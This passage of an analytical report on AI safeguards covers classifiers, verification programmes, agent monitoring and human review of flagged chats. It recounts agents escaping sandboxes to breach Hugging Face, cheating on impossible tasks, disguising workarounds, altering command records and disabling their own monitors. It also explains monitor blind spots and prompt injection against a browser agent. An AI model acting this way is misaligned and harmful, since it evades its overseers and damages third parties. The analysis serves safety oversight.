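OpenAI had faced a similar choice four months earlier with Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes the model as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution.

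OpenAI's classifiers look for suspicious activity and reroute risky traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Like Anthropic's 5%, that is an average across all users. Security professionals are the most likely to be rerouted because their ordinary work resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the program's owner or from someone planning to break into it.

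At first, only a test version of the command-line tool told users when it had rerouted them. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a discussion thread from February, a paying customer describes noticing that the tool had slowed down and then finding GPT-5.2 named in its logs. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a guide for programmers, Vaughan (2026) says that users have documented dozens of false positives on the tool's public issue page. Reports like these establish that harmless work was being rerouted, but not how often, because nobody knows how many affected users didn't notice or didn't complain.

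OpenAI's system acts on accounts as well as single requests. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could cause the system to reroute everything a user sent until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. In February OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, but its help page for GPT-5.6, a later model, still describes account-level checks. These are milder than before. They delay an answer while a further automated check runs, and the user can choose a faster, less capable model instead of waiting. But OpenAI says they can apply to every request from the account, whatever its subject, and that once GPT-5.6 is available in ChatGPT, activity in either Codex or ChatGPT can trigger them in the other.

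An account-level rule mostly affects a small group of people. Suppose the rule takes effect after five flags in a week, and a typical programmer sends 1,000 requests a week, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag. The programmer can expect one false flag a week and has about a 0.4% chance of reaching five. A security engineer who sends as many requests, each ten times as likely to be falsely flagged, can expect ten and has a 97% chance of reaching five, assuming errors are independent in both cases. If the rule also applies to other products, it will slow the engineer's unrelated tasks there, such as planning a holiday.

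Account-level checks do have an advantage, since they can catch misuse that looks harmful only in aggregate.

### Verification programmes and their staff

Anthropic and OpenAI now let some specialists past the classifiers after checking who they are. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, individuals verify their identity online and companies can apply for a whole team. OpenAI says it aims for very few users to need the program. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government.

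Better training can't teach a classifier to tell a vaccine researcher from someone building a weapon when both send the same text, but these programmes might distinguish them by checking the person. Verification can also raise precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful. If 10 of 10,000 daily biology flags are harmful, precision is 0.1%. If verified professionals account for 8,000 of the harmless flags and stop triggering the classifier, precision rises to 0.5% without any change to the software.

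People have to do much of the checking. Software can compare a face with a passport, but someone has to judge whether a laboratory is genuine and whether its project needs the capability it asks for. If 100,000 scientists applied, reviewing each application for 30 minutes would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff for a year. People also change jobs, and accounts get stolen, so approvals need renewing and sometimes withdrawing. A large programme has to find and train far more reviewers than a pilot does, as with List's preschool teachers.

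According to OpenAI's help page, approval isn't automatic, and companies can extend access only to approved internal users and tasks. OpenAI tells users whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked to contact support with the request's details. Neither company's announcements give the number of applicants, the number of reviewers or the time a decision takes.

Anthropic is also passing some of the work to its customers. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it plans to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, business customers will keep their data on their own cloud systems and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This gives them more privacy, and Anthropic needs fewer staff. But the quality of review will vary, because some customers will have a security team and others will have nobody who has done this before.

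Verification has so far expanded more slowly than the software. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join a trusted access programme in the coming weeks. The retrained biology classifier reached Fable 5's users in August. On 1 September Anthropic reported that the life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants, and that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations.

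## OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents and the environments it did not cover

AI companies also need safeguards for the agents they run on their own systems. OpenAI's employees use coding agents that can reach some of the company's internal systems, read the code behind its safeguards and sometimes try to change it. In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that examined almost all of this coding work. Four months later, other OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems from an environment the monitor did not cover, and OpenAI took about a week to notice.

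### What the monitor reads

The monitor is a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it reviews an agent's whole session, including the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool use and the results, and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Within 30 minutes of a session's end, the monitor checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, assigns it a category and a severity level, and alerts staff. People see only the sessions that look suspicious.

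By March OpenAI had run the monitor for five months, on tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff had provoked bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as an agent scheming against its users. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, was outside the monitor's coverage.

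A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for a small team to keep up with. If there were 30 million sessions, only one in 30,000 led to such an alert. The alerts were also useful. In one case, an agent that was denied access to something tried several ways around the restriction and disguised what it was doing before switching to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

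### Why employee reports cannot establish the miss rate

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that might have gone unnoticed. Catching what employees notice is a minimum requirement for a monitor, but it does not show what share of all misbehaviour the monitor catches.

Suppose agents misbehave in 200 sessions. In 50 the problem is obvious, such as a deleted file that the user needed, and in the other 150 it is subtle. The monitor flags all 50 obvious cases and 30 of the subtle ones. Employees report ten cases, all obvious. The monitor has caught all ten reported cases but only 80 of the 200 that occurred, so its miss rate is 60%.

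Employees can report only the misbehaviour they notice, so the comparison does not test the monitor on a random sample. The reports will not include agents that successfully hide something from their users, although finding such agents is one of the main reasons to have a monitor. A small number of reports would be weak evidence even if the sample were random. A monitor that misses a quarter of all cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching ten out of ten.

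OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic. A better method is to plant known misbehaviour and count how much the monitor finds. The monitor scored perfectly on one such test, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were supposed to have no contact with one another or the open internet. Most of the agents later involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

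*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code.

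OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for these evaluations. The agents ran without classifiers to block dangerous cyber work, without the product system prompt that tells a model how to behave, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's chain-of-thought monitors also "did not run" on the evaluations.

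Turning off the classifiers made sense because a test can't measure hacking ability if a classifier blocks the hacking. That reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the agents' work and alerts staff.

OpenAI would have had to adapt the monitor it described in March before using it in hacking tests. The monitor was built to flag attempts to get around security controls, and agents in a hacking test are told to attack something. Unless it could distinguish the assigned attack from an unauthorised one, staff would get too many false alerts for it to be useful.

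The March monitor also reviewed sessions only after they ended, while many ExploitGym agents ran for days. A large share of the agents on the message board stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, roughly 21 hours after confidential data first left Hugging Face's servers. Reviewing those sessions within 30 minutes of their end would have been too late to prevent the breach.

### 99.9% of what?

The March coverage figure was only for internal coding traffic. It did not include evaluations or training runs, so it did not measure how closely OpenAI watched its agents in general. In August, OpenAI described its earlier coverage less precisely, as "many" of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use.

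Even a single coverage figure for the whole company could have hidden the gap. Suppose a developer has 10 million coding sessions of 20 minutes each and 50,000 evaluation runs of 48 hours each. Its monitor covers 99.9% of the coding sessions and none of the evaluation runs. There are 100 serious incidents in the coding sessions and 700 in the evaluation runs.

| What the developer counts | Coding agents | Evaluation agents | Overall coverage |
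|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions or runs | 10 million | 50,000 | 99.4% |
| Hours of activity | 3.3 million | 2.4 million | 58% |
| Serious incidents | 100 | 700 | 12% |

The last row matters most, but a developer cannot calculate it in advance because the developer does not know where the incidents will happen. The developer can still report coverage separately for each kind of activity and name the kinds it does not monitor at all.

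This was a case of the fourth outcome in the first section, because nobody had extended the safeguard to where it was needed. OpenAI had concentrated its strongest protections on products and on its employees' coding agents, so a research model that no customer would ever use could be as dangerous as a product but have far less protection.

### The warnings that OpenAI received

OpenAI had other ways to detect problems, including network security tools, and some of them worked. Its technical report on the incident describes several warnings that came before the company understood what was happening.

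| Date | What OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
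| 5 July | After the shared service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the known routes in, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask about OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later, and connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July |

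OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another and were back on the internet by 8 July, within a day or so of the restart.

The June warning came two weeks before the breach. The responders had worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not know how important this was. One possible reason for letting the run continue is that almost any suspicious activity can have an innocent explanation in a hacking test. For example, an agent scanning a network looks fairly normal in ExploitGym, though it would be alarming in an accounts department.

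OpenAI's staff investigated the June and July alerts, so this was not the alert fatigue seen in hospitals. But they treated the problems as narrower than they were, and what one group learned did not reach everyone who needed it.

The alert on 19 July was also partly luck. It concerned later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that were not part of the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its involvement only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

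### Would the present safeguards have stopped it?

In August OpenAI said that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a later replay of the recorded activity, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

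The timing depends on what counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents first reached the internet after the restart just after midnight on 8 July, and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after agents first reached the internet would have come about 76 hours before the first data extraction. The replay's timing therefore probably starts from a later event, perhaps when an agent found another way out on the night of 9 July. If so, the result does not show whether the system would have detected the earlier internet access.

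OpenAI also tested three of its production safeguards after the incident:

- **System prompt and harness.** The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. With the versions from OpenAI's products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside their task "can drop over 100x".
- **Auto-review.** It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.
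- **Cyber classifiers.** They would have flagged the agents' work on high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe.

OpenAI called the first two results preliminary. Even a hundredfold drop may not be enough when a company runs many agents at once. If 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of attacking something outside their task, about 200 of them will do so. If the chance falls to 0.01%, the expected number is two, and there is still an 86% chance of at least one attack, assuming the agents act independently. In July they did not, because agents that found a way through a control shared it with the others.

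The classifier result does not show that the classifiers can detect when an agent has left its sandbox and is attacking a real company. ExploitGym's tasks require agents to write attacks, so a classifier could flag the high-risk ones because the work is dangerous. The test could hardly have been run with the classifiers on.

All these tests also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI says it used findings from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so that it could search past training runs. If the system in the replay included those improvements, it was tested partly on the case used to improve it. The replay is then a useful check that a known failure would not recur, but it shows little about how well the system would find a new kind of misbehaviour.

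A replay of one incident cannot show the false positive rate either. A monitor that sent an alert for every ExploitGym agent would also have warned staff more than a day before the breach, but they would have learned to ignore its alerts.

### What the independent investigation adds

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information from their report.

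Their report confirms much of OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but it does not independently confirm that the new safeguards work. The effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the investigation's scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They say, however, that it seems likely the cyber classifiers would have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

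Some of the evidence supports OpenAI's confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor reading it would have had plenty to flag.

In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had at least once made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors use different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators.

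The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they found that it was often unreliable. It missed some of the altered records and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A monitor has a narrower job than an investigator and may do it better, but OpenAI's monitors would have had to judge the same kinds of transcript.

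Close reading is expensive too. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading 50,000 evaluation runs would cost about $15 million. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper because it involves fewer questions about each transcript, but a cheap first check is still valuable because the runs are long.

### How OpenAI extended the monitoring

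By the end of August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable, the rule also covers all other tool use.

The requirement depends on what a model can do, so it applies even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This closes the gap that mattered in July, but OpenAI has to know how capable a model is while it is still in training.

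OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. It aims for the system to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, the ExploitGym run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a severe alert should continue only if staff can show that the alert is wrong. However, the rule might not have applied to the June alert, since a network scan may not count as severe.

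The two half-hour limits add up to an hour, which would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and is clarifying who can pause a run and who can approve its restart.

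The pause rule will be harder to keep as coverage grows. Suppose a company gets ten severe but false alerts a week, and its staff have time to clear eight within the limit, so it needlessly pauses two runs. If it monitors ten times as much activity with the same staff, it will get 100 such alerts and needlessly pause 92 runs. Researchers who lose time to these pauses may press for a higher threshold, and tired responders may be too quick to call an alert false.

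By October OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The system had also become a cascade, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes as four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, the low-compute classifiers that Google uses to detect misuse. Later layers include a reviewer model that examines the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent that can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to intervene.

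As with Google's cascade, cases that the probes miss may never reach the later layers. The probes may also need frequent retesting, because a model in training changes continually. OpenAI says it evaluates the system on recorded incidents and also with simulated attacks, attempts to evade it, and audits of current internal traffic. These additional tests could provide evidence about missed cases that employee reports could not.

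### The first months of wider coverage

In September, soon after OpenAI extended the monitor, a model in training used a mistake in the network's configuration to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. In July, 11 days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

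This incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew the answer in advance, and it shows that both the monitoring and the response could work in a training run. But it is a single incident, reported by the developer, involving the kind of behaviour that OpenAI had just been looking for. The sandbox had also failed again, and the monitor shortened the model's time on the internet but did not prevent it from getting access.

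In October, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that two agents had disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs, and that others had launched software with monitoring switched off. In March, OpenAI had reported more than 99.9% monitoring coverage for coding work. If agents can start work that the monitor does not see, a coverage figure can go out of date without anyone at the company deciding to monitor less.

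## Human review of flagged conversations when monitoring covers most traffic

OpenAI's monitor for internal agents alerts staff to problems on the company's own systems. AI companies also monitor customers' conversations, where an alert can lead to a ban or a call to the police. Software can now check most of these conversations cheaply, but people still make the most serious decisions, and a company can't add reviewers as easily as it can run more copies of a classifier.

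### From a flag to a ban or the police

OpenAI described how it reviews flagged conversations in April 2026. Automated systems look for signs of harm using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

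If the offence deserves a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. OpenAI investigates a small share of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against structured criteria. It tells the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. According to Gizmodo, a human reviewer has to make that judgement.

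Companies therefore need people mainly to judge what a user intends and whether to involve the police. They can automate milder measures with less risk, because these are easier to reverse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists several measures short of a ban, including warnings, slower access and suspension.

OpenAI handles child sexual abuse material separately, reporting it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of offenders is probably lower, since OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or file.

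### How Claude's self-assessment works

Anthropic now has Claude check its own conversations for misuse. According to *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), after each answer the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm is involved and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review.

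The check needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড* puts the added computation at under 2%, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

Business Today reports that self-assessment has run on a large portion of Claude's global traffic since June and works with every Claude model since Fable 5. Users do not see the assessments. Self-assessment blocks nothing, so Anthropic still relies on its other safeguards to stop harmful answers. The flags go to offline review, and Anthropic also uses the results to improve its other classifiers.

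Broad monitoring has already found harm that Anthropic's other methods missed. According to Prothom Alo, in August alone self-assessment identified more than 100,000 cases of child sexual abuse content linked to one customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. Self-assessment also seems to recognise some kinds of misuse it was not trained on. When researchers removed certain fraud and cyberattack examples from the training data, it still detected 90% of such cases.

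One objection to self-assessment is that the same model writes the answer and judges the conversation. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that has tricked Claude into helping may still influence Claude's assessment of the exchange. A separate classifier is less exposed to this, though it may understand the conversation less well. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harm, especially when users deliberately try to evade it, and uses it alongside other safeguards.

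### What the 78%, 94% and 1% measure

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its reported false positive rate is 1%.

The first two figures measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes, and not the share of all harmful conversations that self-assessment finds. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier flags 700 of them along with 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000 flagged conversations. At worst, the 780 include all 300 harmless ones and self-assessment finds none of the 300 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, so its recall is 48%. At best, the 780 include all 700 harmful ones and self-assessment also finds the 300 that the classifier missed, so its recall is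 100%. The real figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the 78% alone is not enough to determine where in that range it falls.

If Anthropic used the same classifier to decide which flags were false, a harmful conversation flagged only by self-assessment would have counted as a false positive in the comparison.

A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high if people had to read every flag. On ten million conversations a day, it would produce about 100,000 false flags, enough to occupy the 1,400 reviewers in the first section's example.

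### Reading only the urgent flags

Priority scores let a company send reviewers a small part of the flagged conversations. Suppose that 1,000 of the ten million daily conversations are harmful, including 100 that are urgent, and treat the 78% and 94% as true recall. Self-assessment would then flag 780 harmful conversations, 94 of them urgent. If all 94 get a high priority score, and so does one in every 100 false flags, the high-priority queue would contain about 1,100 conversations. Fifteen reviewers could read them in a day at 5 minutes each, and nearly 9% would be urgent.

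Nobody would read the other 686 harmful conversations that self-assessment had flagged. Some flagged urgent cases might also go unread, because the 94% measures how often self-assessment flags urgent cases, not how highly it scores them. If a fifth of the 94 got a low score, reviewers would see about 75 of the 100 urgent cases.

Threats that develop slowly are especially easy to score too low, because each conversation may look harmless on its own. A company can reduce this problem by counting the low-priority flags on each account. That count would have made the customer linked to 100,000 cases in August stand out, but it would not single out a person who describes violent plans in three or four conversations.

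Two of Anthropic's internal investigations show how much software can reduce the reading staff have to do. About 50,000 contractors used Claude with its bioweapon filters off, and the setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they generated around 133 million exchanges, far more than staff could have read. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check the contractors' messages.

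The other investigation looked for hacking tests in which Claude had reached the real internet. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic then had Claude review. People would have needed about 770,000 hours to read them at 5 minutes each. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding known cases is a minimum requirement, just as OpenAI's monitor needed at least to find the problems its employees had reported.

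Staff can also read a random sample of the transcripts that a model did not flag. This check does not rely on the model to detect harm, but the sample has to be large. If one transcript in 1,000 were harmful, a random sample of 30 would have a 3% chance of including at least one, compared with 95% for a sample of 3,000.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

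OpenAI said it had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It had considered referring the account to the police but decided that the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", its threshold for a referral. OpenAI also said it avoids excessive enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns.

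The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account, based on anonymous sources. *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) relays the Journal's report that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. The leaders decided against it, according to UNN's summary of the Journal's report, *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

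OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, and discovered the shooter's second account once the police had named the shooter. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the shooter had got past the systems meant to keep banned users out.

### Threshold, judgement or staffing?

OpenAI attributes its decision to the threshold. The Journal's account suggests that judgement mattered too, since employees who knew about the same conversations interpreted them differently. "Credible" and "imminent" are both open to interpretation, and a reviewer could reasonably read several days of violent scenarios as either fantasy or preparation.

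The automated systems found the account, staff investigated it, and about a dozen people reportedly discussed it, which is more attention than most flagged accounts could get. None of these reports attributes the outcome to a shortage of reviewers, and more reviewers applying the same threshold in the same way would not have changed it.

The second account was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI's ban did not keep the user out and the company did not connect the new account with the old one. A ban is much less useful if the user can open another account, and it may make the person harder to track.

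It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* reports that police had already had contact with the shooter over mental health. They might have acted on a June 2025 warning about gun violence, but the attack came eight months after the ban.

### How referrals have changed

In a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister, OpenAI promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to prioritize finding the most dangerous ones. It also promised stronger rules for contacting the police and a direct point of contact for Canadian law enforcement. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to review previously flagged cases to make sure the RCMP had received the right ones.

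By April, OpenAI described its referral criteria as flexible. It said a user might pose an imminent and credible risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. The stated threshold was still an imminent and credible risk, so the main change was to the evidence reviewers could accept.

OpenAI said in October that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by place or outcome. The number may well have risen since the shooting, but readers cannot tell from the October figure by how much, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

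OpenAI says the police made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the second half of 2025. The increase shows growing interest from the police rather than more warnings from the company.

OpenAI is also adding automated measures that do not involve the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user appears fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after this happens several times. These measures can reach many more people than a referral team can, but a paused user, like a banned one, may be able to open another account.

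British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also accuses the company of not making the reforms it promised. These are allegations, and OpenAI's letter and later announcements are its own account of what it has changed.

### The case against a lower threshold

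A lower referral threshold will catch more dangerous people, but it will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI investigates 10,000 users a year for violent conversations, and five of them would go on to attack someone. A high threshold produces 200 referrals, including two of the five. A lower threshold produces 2,000 referrals, including four of the five. The lower threshold therefore identifies two more attackers and reports 1,798 more harmless people.

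Saving the victims of two potential attackers could justify a great many mistaken police visits, but these visits can frighten people who are already in distress. Some users may also stop discussing violent thoughts anywhere that could lead to help. The police have to check each report, so a large number of weak reports could delay their response to a strong one.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects OpenAI's stricter approach to flag more people wrongly. He told CityNews that automated searches for child abuse images had caught parents who photographed their child in the bath, and that innocent people had struggled to get off no-fly lists. He also argued that society should not leave these rules to private companies, since they affect how much privacy people can expect.

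Monitoring most traffic makes that concern more pressing. Anthropic says self-assessment collects no additional data, because Claude has already processed the conversation. But the company may keep flagged conversations for investigation, and with a 1% false positive rate across a large share of traffic, many of those conversations will belong to people who did nothing wrong.

### How reliable are the reviewers?

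People tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The same figures would not apply to safety reviewers, who read conversations instead of searching pictures. But a reviewer who has dismissed 99 violent stories in a row as fiction may well expect the next one to be fiction too.

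The relevant figure is the share of real cases in the reviewer's queue, not in all traffic. In the example above, under 1% of all flags were harmful, compared with nearly 9% of the high-priority ones. Priority scores may therefore help reviewers recognise real cases as well as saving them time. A company can also add known harmful examples to the queue, which makes real cases less unexpected and lets the company measure how many the reviewers miss.

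A second reviewer can help, but the benefit depends on how the company settles disagreements. Suppose each reviewer recognises 80% of real threats, wrongly escalates 5% of harmless cases, and makes errors independently of the other.

| Rule for escalating a case | Real threats escalated | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 5% |
| Either of two reviewers is enough | 96% | 9.75% |
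| Both reviewers must agree | 64% | 0.25% |

Both two-person rules double the amount of reading. In practice the differences would be smaller, because reviewers with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Adding people also does not settle a disagreement about what the rule means, so someone still has to decide. In the Tumbler Ridge debate, leaders reportedly overruled the employees who wanted to warn the police.

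Reviewers also need to know the language and the place. The meaning of a threat may depend on slang, a local feud or the name of a school, and an urgent referral has to reach the right police force. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015, while hatred of the Rohingya minority was spreading on the site in Myanmar.

AI companies could face a similar shortage as their products spread. The guard models in the section on long inputs did best in English, so companies may need human reviewers most in the languages where qualified ones are hardest to find. Translation can partly make up for the shortage, but it may lose the tone that distinguishes a joke from a threat.

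### What OpenAI publishes about its reviewers

OpenAI's April account of its review process omits the number of reviewers, the languages they cover and how long they take. OpenAI had earlier described them only as "a small team", and it may have hired more people since. The April account also gives no time limit for reviewing a user who may be planning violence, although OpenAI set half-hour limits for alerts about its own agents.

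Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 referrals in three months reflect the number of dangerous users or the number of cases staff had time to investigate. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful data would include how many flagged conversations people read, how long urgent ones waited, and what the police found after a referral.

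## A browser-agent pilot that was widened in stages

In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 paying users a browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, and described the release as a pilot that would help make the extension safer. It lets Claude read web pages, click, type and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged in to. Anthropic has since opened it to every paid plan. Over the same period, the share of test attacks that got past the safeguards fell from 11.2% to zero for some models. This suggests that the safeguards improved as more people used them, although Anthropic also changed the models and the tests.

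The main danger is prompt injection. An agent reads its user's instructions and the text of a web page together, so it can mistake something on the page for an instruction from the user. If someone asks Claude to draft replies to their email, it might instead obey an order in one of the messages. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need access to the user's computer.

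### The first 1,000 users

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports a test with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude followed instructions in a malicious message and deleted a user's emails. New safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%. They also reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types.

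About one attack in nine still worked, so Anthropic also limited the damage an attack could do. It looked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or sensitive. It blocked Claude from financial, adult and pirated-content sites, and had Claude ask users before it published anything, made a purchase or shared personal data. Anthropic ran its tests in an "autonomous mode" that skips many of these confirmations, so attacks would probably succeed less than 11.2% of the time against users who kept them on.

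Some outsiders doubted that any such product could be safe. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated his view that browser extensions of this kind were probably "fatally flawed", but he credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

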